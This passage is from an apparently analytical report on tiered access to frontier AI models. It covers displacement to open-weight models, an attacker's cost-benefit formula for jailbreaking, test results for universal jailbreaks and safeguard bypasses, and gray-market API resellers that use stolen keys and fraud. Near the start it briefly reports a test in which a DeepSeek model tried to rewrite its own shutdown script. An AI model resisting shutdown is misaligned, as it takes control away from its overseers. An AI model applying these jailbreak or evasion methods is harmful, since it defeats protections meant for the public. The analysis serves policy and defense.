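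The providers also expect security companies to pass the benefits on. OpenAI gives vetted access to firms such as Cisco and SentinelOne because their products already protect many customers. A network company can block a likely route of attack before a permanent fix is ready, and hospitals that use its equipment benefit without applying for access themselves. This works best for widely used software. Programs that a hospital wrote itself, or old equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports, may get no such attention unless someone at the hospital has the tools and time to check them.

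## The move to open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

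Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Its solution was to switch to an open-weight model, which a blocked attacker could also have done.

### What safety loses when people switch

Other users leave because of price. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a million tokens of output in June cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. The saving on a finished job can be smaller, because some models need more tokens than others. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

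Someone who runs a model on their own machine is not subject to the provider's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. The model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away with modest effort.

Many users of open-weight models never download them, though. They send requests to the developer's service or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and these hosts can monitor and block requests. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organization Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The test concerned the model's own misbehavior, not misuse by a customer, but it shows how much protection can be lost when someone downloads only the weights.

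### The argument of "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the most direct case that restriction displaces risk. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly arguing against limits on the release of open-weight models. Applied to tiers, the restricted product becomes the strong closed model, and open-weight models become the place people go instead. The argument then has four premises:

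1. Restriction leaves demand in place, because most countries and organizations cannot build a frontier model themselves.
2. People who are shut out find other channels, such as unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware.
3. Those channels have less supervision than the one they left.
4. Restriction does not remove the underlying danger, because users can strip the safeguards from any model they are able to train further.

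Gomes concludes that restriction alone may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

There is good evidence that most of the world depends on models built elsewhere. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. But tiered access leaves much less demand unmet than a ban would. A company in Brazil that cannot get Mythos can still use Fable for nearly everything. Those with a strong reason to switch to open-weight models are people whose work the classifiers block, such as virologists and exploit writers, and people who cannot afford the closed models.

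Gomes's evidence for the claim that people find other channels is mostly about computer chips and office workers. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both findings show that some people get around bans, but not what share of people do. The smuggling figure does not show how many buyers gave up, and a single employee is enough to put an organization among the 69%. The smugglers' customers also wanted the restricted chip itself and paid extra to get it. In the simple model of total risk, they belong to *c*, the share who get past a restriction, rather than *b*, the share who accept a substitute. If AI users behave the same way, providers should worry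 more about jailbreaks and resold accounts than about GLM.

The Gartner survey fits the premise about supervision poorly, because an employee who secretly uses a public chatbot escapes the employer's monitoring, but the chatbot's provider still sees every request. Hugging Face is a better example for Gomes because its requests moved from a monitored service to private hardware.

Gomes cites an experiment that cheaply removed safeguards from an open-weight model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It altered the closed model through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, so closed models can have this weakness too. But both models are years old, and a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer uploads and cut the customer off, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

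The argument is therefore strongest where a blocked user has no supervised alternative. Gomes accepts that combining restrictions with such an alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud, would keep more activity where people can audit it. Today's tiers are closer to this arrangement than to an outright ban, because a blocked security team can apply for verification. However, approval takes too long to help a team that is already under attack.

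Gomes proposes building supervision into the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the strongest models to approved installations and check in regularly with a licensing authority. Older chips would stay in use for years without these features. The record would also miss most attempts to remove a model's safeguards, because it would cover only training runs above a set size and, by Gomes' account, removing safeguards takes hardly any computing power.

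### What happened while Fable 5 was offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 after a US government order, and restored it in early July. The withdrawal was an accidental experiment, since developers could still use OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies and publishes how much traffic each one gets.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses this data to argue that GLM took Anthropic's customers. The table gives the percentage of OpenRouter's traffic, measured in input tokens, that went to each company or group of companies.

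| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the launch week, and Z.ai's rose by 6.7. But the combined share of the Chinese companies, which mostly offer open-weight models, hardly changed, so Z.ai's new customers seem to have come largely from its Chinese rivals.

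Anthropic's loss also looks smaller in absolute terms, because OpenRouter's total traffic was growing. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable existed. Apparently, many people who lost Fable either went back to Anthropic's other models or had never stopped using them.

The timing also suggests that the release of a new model, rather than the loss of Fable, drove the rise in GLM traffic. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after Fable went offline. In the three days before the announcement, developers could have switched to the older GLM-5.1, but its traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens a day earlier in the month to between 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend. GLM traffic jumped only when the new model came out. Tunguz, an investor who follows OpenRouter's figures, finds that open-weight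 models usually get a surge of use after a launch.

The post puts Z.ai's share at zero in early June, but the post's own daily figures imply that GLM-5.1 already had nearly 2%. Correcting this makes Z.ai's gain somewhat smaller.

The outage was also a mild test, because Fable had been available for only three days, few companies had built anything on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. A longer shutdown of every strong Claude model might have led many more people to switch to other models. OpenRouter's data also leaves out developers who buy directly from Anthropic and anyone who runs a model privately, and its users can switch more easily than most because they choose models from a menu. Gordon quotes a consultant who expected companies and governments to look for models from outside the US, which might take years to show up in usage data.

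Price explains the popularity of Chinese models better than refusals do. According to Gordon, the four most-used models on OpenRouter already came from Chinese companies in the week Fable was launched and withdrawn. OpenRouter's analysts estimate that Chinese open models cost 60–90% less than the leading American ones (Fortune, 2026). A provider could therefore lose these customers even if its safeguards blocked only harmful requests.

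Past shutdowns are a poor guide to whether public-tier users will move to open-weight models. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023, after the country's privacy regulator took action against it, open-weight models were far weaker than they are now. When OpenAI cut off API users in China in 2024, Chinese companies competed for them, but those users had lost all official access to OpenAI's models, while public-tier users have lost only part of their access.

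### Which models misusers choose

Lawful developers may switch to open-weight models to save money without making anyone less safe. Displacement affects safety only if people who intend harm switch too, and the main evidence on which models those people use is threat reports from AI companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders included a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian officials, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, and a lone French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month using stolen API keys. All of them used Claude, although they could have downloaded a capable open-weight model and run it without any company monitoring them.

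In the misuse cases Anthropic reports, the actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in these cases, apart from one case of distillation. Fable's safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that state-backed and criminal groups were still using commercial models. Some had built or adopted software to register accounts in bulk and get anonymous access to premium tiers, so they evidently value something about the closed models. One Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that was not yet on sale, and failed each time. Google had reported in February that Xanthorox, a service that claimed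 to have its own criminal model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

The reports show that many misusers stay with closed models, but they cannot show what share of all misusers do so, because each company's records cover only its own users. Google also found a program that criminals had probably written with AI to attack a previously unknown flaw. It did not think they had used Gemini, and the model could have been open-weight.

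People who misuse models also don't always want the strongest one. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware that Google examined, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. An open-weight model could probably do the same job. People who misuse closed models this way may have chosen them for convenience, and might switch to open-weight models if providers made access harder.

Some attackers use both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that asked ChatGPT for help with phishing. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the group wanted to automate the phishing and run it on DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

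A misuser can both stay with a closed model and move to an open-weight one, asking the closed model the innocent-looking questions and taking the rest to an open-weight model that won't refuse. The harm that remains after a restriction then depends on what the two models can do together, so testing the open-weight model alone may underestimate *r*.

### How open-weight models answer harmful requests

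The safeguards on Chinese open-weight models work better against some requests than others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks without the malicious framing, allowing up to 300 rounds of work on each, and it never refused. A criminal who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without a jailbreak. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often and in more detail than American models.

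SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test with it. SaferAI's result probably differs from CAISI's because the two organizations worded their requests differently.

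Other models are similar to GLM-5.2 in this respect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

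All of these tests left the models' trained refusals in place. Someone with the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. The refusals may still stop a careless or unskilled user, and a company that hosts the model can add its own filters.

### What a weaker substitute is worth

Even if every blocked misuser switched to an open-weight model, a restriction would still prevent some harm as long as that model was less capable. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model that the two governments had tested by July. They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It did not use any of the flaws to reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models, with their system-level safeguards switched off, reached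 that outcome with an average of 20 flaws. In AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

For someone who wants to take over well-defended computers, then, *r* was well below 1 in July. But average results understate what an attacker can achieve by trying until one attempt succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once it had a way in.

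A weaker model is also good enough for much ordinary crime. The operations in Anthropic's threat report used familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. AI made these attacks faster and let one person do the work of several. A model some months behind the frontier can offer much of the same help, so *r* may be close to 1 for a fraudster but still low for someone who needs a new way to break into a browser. Tiers should therefore prevent more of the harm that depends on new exploits, until open-weight models catch up.

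How hard it is for a misuser to switch depends on how much privacy they want. Moving from Claude to a hosted version of GLM-5.2 can take minutes, and two popular coding tools added the model on the day it came out, but the host could still read the requests. To escape supervision, a person has to run the model on hardware they control. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-center chips, and few individuals own such chips, though anyone with the money can rent them. Gomes notes that smaller open-weight models now run on ordinary computers, but these models are less capable.

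Even lawful developers seldom switch models completely. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes an observer who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send GLM-5.2 only some of their work. Some developers were happy with the model after a weekend's trial, while others complained that its reasoning went in circles. It also used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, which offsets part of its price advantage.

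### Who decides when the weights come out

Nobody can recall published weights, so much depends on what developers check before release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those models had one available by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately.

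On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek adopted a stricter policy that requires one approval for offering a model on its online service and a separate one for publishing the weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with the leading closed models. The policy could delay the most dangerous releases, although DeepSeek still judges its own models.

A common way to assess a release is to ask how much risk it adds to that posed by existing models. By that standard, a developer can fairly say that one more model changes little when a similar one can already be downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the size of this added risk is unclear and notes that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)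 warns that small additions can accumulate. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, each increase would look minor, but after seven releases the danger would have nearly doubled.

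## How tiers change the incentive to jailbreak

Someone who wants to misuse AI but finds open-weight models too weak can try to jailbreak the public tier. Anthropic has sold one model as both Fable and Mythos since June 2026, so anyone who fully gets past Fable's safeguards gets the capabilities of Mythos.

An attacker gains more from a jailbreak when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. In one of Anthropic's tests of exploit writing, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. A complete jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would be worth much more to an attacker than one of Opus 5. Anthropic expected criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to attempt jailbreaks, and it designed Fable 5's safeguards to withstand sustained efforts.

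Jailbreaking Fable is attractive because Anthropic sells its strongest model to everyone with some of its abilities blocked. That would be true even if Anthropic gave Mythos to nobody, because the same classifiers would still block the same abilities in Fable. Vetted users may make jailbreaking more tempting by publishing impressive results, but the privileged tier mainly reduces the incentive, because a trusted access program gives lawful specialists another way to use the blocked abilities.

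### Who still has a reason to try

In July, Anthropic said it expected to block penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors." Until then, specialists in this work had to use another model, do without one, or attempt a jailbreak.

Approved access can remove most of the temptation to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit at the ordinary access level and 90% with Daybreak Blue. Few people who can get this help legitimately would risk losing their account by jailbreaking the model.

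A jailbreak attempt is also stronger evidence that the user is a criminal once most specialists have approved access. Suppose 900 specialists and 100 criminals try to jailbreak a model in one month, so 10% of them are criminals. If 800 of the specialists get approved access that meets their needs and stop trying, 200 people are left and half of them are criminals. The provider can examine 200 accounts more closely than 1,000, and it will suspend fewer innocent people.

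OpenAI's enforcement helps separate the two groups. When an account looks risky, OpenAI may invite its owner to apply for trusted access, and may also restrict or ban the account. An owner who ignores the invitation and keeps trying looks more suspicious, but this is weak evidence because many lawful users, such as individuals who qualify only for Anthropic's lowest level, can't get what they need by applying.

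Bug bounties also make it harder to tell whether a jailbreak attempt is hostile. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through the platform HackerOne, so some of the people attacking Fable are doing what the company asked. Anthropic would need to know which accounts belong to these researchers before it could treat the other attempts as hostile.

### The attacker's calculation

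An attacker who fails to jailbreak a model can usually still use a substitute, so the gain from a jailbreak is only what it adds to that substitute. Let *G* be the value of the privileged abilities to the attacker and *S* the value of the best alternative, after paying for it. The attacker has a probability *p* of breaking the safeguards and using the result before the provider stops them. The attempt costs *K* in time and money, and with probability *d* the provider catches the attacker, who then loses *L*. Trying is worthwhile if

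*p*(*G* − *S*) > *K* + *dL*

In this invented example, a criminal expects to earn $100,000 with the privileged abilities and $40,000 with an open-weight model. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, costs $5,000, and carries a 50% chance of losing accounts and preparation worth $4,000. The other rows change only the numbers shown in them.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
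| Starting numbers | $12,000 | $7,000 | +$5,000 |
| Stronger closed model (*G* = $160,000) | $24,000 | $7,000 | +$17,000 |
| Better open-weight model (*S* = $80,000) | $4,000 | $7,000 | −$3,000 |
| Stronger safeguards (*p* = 5%, *K* = $10,000) | $3,000 | $12,000 | −$9,000 |
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak (*p* = 80%, *K* = $500) | $48,000 | $2,500 | +$45,500 |

The last row shows why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Anyone who gets a copy can attempt attacks that were not worth the trouble before.

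An approved specialist has little to gain from a jailbreak, because *S* is nearly as large as *G*, and *L* includes the loss of approved access. For a misuser, *S* depends mostly on open-weight models, or on the price of buying someone else's privileged access. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it predicted that other companies could offer models of the same class with fewer protections within six to 12 months, according to SC Media. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes at least close to that class.

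A better substitute makes jailbreaking less attractive, but safety doesn't improve if criminals do the same damage with the substitute. Jailbreaks could therefore become less common even as harm increases.

### How well the barriers hold

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI could break every frontier system it tested. The time required ranged from 10 minutes for some kinds of harmful content to five hours for biological misuse, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in half a year. A model's general capability predicted very little about its resistance. Davies attributed resistance to the developer's investment in safeguards. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests that a provider can raise *K* by spending money on safeguards.

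AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Later models have done better in outside tests.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Bug bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
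| Fable 5 | AISI | Brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable alone |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person. A criminal group could put in that much time, and a state could put in far more. AISI's progress in a brief test also suggests that hours are a poor measure of difficulty, because expert testers can get further in less time.

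The testing of Fable 5 did produce "a handful of successful jailbreaks," according to SC Media, but none were universal. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI, had 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks on file before the one that made headlines in June. Its business depends on such discoveries, so it has reason to stress them. Anthropic had reason to play them down when it answered another public claim soon after launch. Kovacs reports that the company found that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

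Both sides can be right, because jailbreaks differ in what they achieve. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 at the critical level, but it does the scoring itself, on a scale it helped write.

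Four of Trajectory Labs' test sessions with Fable 5.1 had borderline results. The testers obtained a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects such models to produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable contributed little. If they can't, testing Fable alone understates the danger.

Automated attacks produced the most pessimistic conclusion. Franco (2026) made hundreds of thousands of attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims, and had three other models check each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. But the aims spanned ten categories of harm, and Fable's strictest classifiers cover only a few areas, so a success outside those areas may not have given the attacker any of the abilities reserved for Mythos users.

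### Astra and its successor

OpenAI measured how often its models refuse a fixed set of jailbreak prompts when its other safeguards are off.

| Type of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Severe biological risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is biased toward Astra because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to break earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the high scores more credible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the cybersecurity result as one layer of a larger system. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals still faces classifiers and account bans.

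After the four outside companies had failed to find new jailbreaks, OpenAI found some that produced help with exploit development and added protections against them. One part of its search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's automated testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers cannot see, so finding a jailbreak from outside should be harder.

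Some harmful requests may not need a jailbreak. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did not refuse about one in six, though SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary in how dangerous they are.

Newer models can be easier to jailbreak than older ones. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the problem only partly mitigated. OpenAI also describes both as its most capable models for cybersecurity, so attackers have more to gain from jailbreaking them.

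### Slow and costly rather than impossible

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. In the attacker's calculation, this raises *K* and *d* and lowers *p*.

A slow search for a jailbreak is easier to catch. If an attacker needs hundreds of requests, the classifiers have many chances to detect the attempt, and Anthropic can connect the requests through its stored traffic. Once the company knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain the classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the new classifier blocks the technique that led to the June suspension in over 99% of cases. An attacker who spent months on a jailbreak may therefore get only days of use from it, but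 a jailbreak of a downloaded open-weight model keeps working for as long as the attacker keeps the copy.

This strategy suits biology better than cybersecurity. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer of defense in biology, because someone making a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In cybersecurity, one answer may be enough, because an attacker who uses a jailbreak to get a working exploit for widely used software still has the exploit if the jailbreak is fixed the next day. Under Anthropic's draft scale, reviewers can raise the severity of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak when a single output is dangerous enough.

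### Did attempts rise or fall?

No public evidence shows whether jailbreak attempts rose or fell after the companies introduced tiers. The providers publish test results and individual cases, but no count of attempts before and after a change in access. The criminal in Anthropic's threat report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, which shows that restricted models attract determined people, but not how many.

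Counts of blocked requests cannot show whether users' behavior has changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. But OpenAI had also made the safeguards more cautious, so the number would have risen even if users had behaved as before.

Even with an accurate count of attempts, a provider could wrongly conclude that criminals had been deterred. In the example with 900 specialists and 100 criminals, the number of people trying falls by 80% although no criminal gives up. The provider would have to estimate how many of the people behind the attempts were lawful specialists, for instance by checking how many flagged accounts later passed vetting.

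A useful public record would give the monthly number of accounts that made serious jailbreak attempts per million active accounts. To keep the months comparable, the provider would run the same detector on a sample of each month's traffic, even as its live classifiers changed. It could also publish how many attempts succeeded at each severity level, how long detection and repair took, and how many of the accounts already had privileged access. Publishing these figures would not reveal how a jailbreak works.

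The severity ratings would need a fixed point of comparison too. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at the time if no other tool could have found the flaw, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it. A fall in average severity could therefore mean that the safeguards had improved or only that other tools had improved.

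Past launches offer a way to test whether tiers affect jailbreaking. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, while Fable 5.1 was on sale more widely. If authorized access reduces jailbreaking, attempts should have fallen more at the security companies that got Mythos 5.1 than at similar companies abroad. Anthropic could check this with existing records if it counted the attempts before deleting the traffic.

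## The gray market for accounts and API access

People who cannot sign up for a model, or who find it too expensive, may be able to buy access from a reseller on the gray market. Most of the evidence concerns developers in China, where Anthropic refuses to sell even the public version of Claude on national security grounds. Since September 2025, it has also refused to sell to businesses elsewhere that are majority-owned by companies based in China.

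### From account suppliers to buyers

Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026) describes how this trade works, drawing partly on informal conversations with people who know it. Suppliers open accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Other specialists sell the foreign phone numbers, payment cards and proof of identity that new accounts need. The reseller, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, pools the accounts. It forwards each customer's request to Anthropic from one of them and passes back the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

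Buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and software developers, as well as companies that route internal work through a reseller. Some buy in bulk and sell smaller packages on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. OpenRouter offers a similar service, but it has open agreements with the providers and discloses where requests go.

Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so if a provider shuts down one reseller, the suppliers and customers remain and another reseller can quickly take its place. The software is also free. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found that 11 of the 17 resale services it identified ran on open-source programs, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) that both are legitimate products, which businesses use to spread requests over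 several accounts.

Willison was summarizing a July 2026 investigation by Matt Lenhard, whose main source was a thread on a Chinese forum. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programs and a directory that holds a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest resellers he tracks get a combined 3.6 million visits a month, according to extracts published by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. This figure doesn't measure how many customers they have, because one buyer can make many visits.

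### Why the access is so cheap

Resellers in China usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Qian puts typical discounts at 70–90%. Okta, which sells login and identity software, gives the same range in its August 2026 investigation, *Free tokens for sale*. A Chinese commenter quoted in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* reports prices between a tenth and a fifth of the official ones.

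Some offers are much cheaper. Lenhard found a package that provided $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or around two cents per dollar of usage. (Lenhard's article gives this as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but he appears to have mistaken yuan for dollars and inverted the ratio.) A seller charging so little is very unlikely to be paying for the access.

Somebody else usually bears the cost:

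| Source of the discount | Who pays for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits for new accounts and startups | AI and cloud companies | Two services' own explanations, reported by Okta |
| One flat-rate subscription split among many buyers | AI companies | Public discussions, reported by Qian |
| Stolen cards, reversed payments and hijacked accounts | Cardholders, account owners and AI companies | Okta and Lenhard; share of the trade unknown |
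| Unprotected customer-service chatbots | The businesses that run them | Lenhard |
| A cheaper model sold under a better one's name | The buyer | Tests of three services by Zhang and colleagues |
| Sale of the customer's prompts and answers | The buyer | Mostly unverified |

A service called Poison Claude openly described using free credits to resell access to AI models. Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100 in credits that they could spend on these models. Poison Claude added accounts with these credits to its pool and charged its own customers 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. Ecomagent, a similar service with fewer than 1,000 users, claimed to rely on startup credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

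Okta also recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company. Its technical report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, or fewer than 100 a day. But *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), also published by Okta, places the same attempts in a single month, or about 3,500 a day. Until Okta corrects one of these accounts, readers can't use the number to judge how intense the fraud is.

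Stolen access can be expensive for the victim. Kirk reports that one software architect got a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorized, and that an organization got a bill for nearly $1 million. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. In data taken from 5,871 infected computers, Okta found dozens of valid API keys and thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI companies. Many of the sessions were general logins for companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the total is not a count of stolen AI accounts.

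The claim that resellers systematically sell their customers' data is much less certain. A reseller can store everything that passes through its server, including long programming sessions that would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian could not verify whether resellers systematically sell the logs or who buys them. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, but nobody has established where they came from.

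Qian thinks that prices as low as 5–10% of the official rate depend on selling logs. Poison Claude is a counterexample if its own explanation is true, because free credits would be enough to support such prices. The best evidence that some logs are sold came in September. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic found that labs had bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, but this doesn't show how many resellers sell them.

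### What buyers get for their money

Zhang and colleagues did the first systematic audit of these services, which they call shadow APIs. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same server addresses and found 17 services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four services have since closed.

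The researchers tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. (Qian's article wrongly implies that they audited all 17.) All three sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints, or combinations of service and model. To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers compared its answers to a set of specially chosen questions with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers most closely resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but differed substantially from its official version.

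In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Other mismatches fit the usual suspicion that resellers substitute worse models. One service's GPT-4o-mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

This kind of test gave the right answer 96% of the time when the researchers knew which model was running, but some of its results on the real services are hard to believe. The test matched two services' GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on that exam. Either the two matches were mistaken or the services switched models between tests.

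The researchers also measured how well the models worked and how they responded to jailbreaks. A higher harmfulness score means a more harmful answer.

| Model and test | Official access | Resold access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on medical exam questions | 83.82% | About 37% at all three services |
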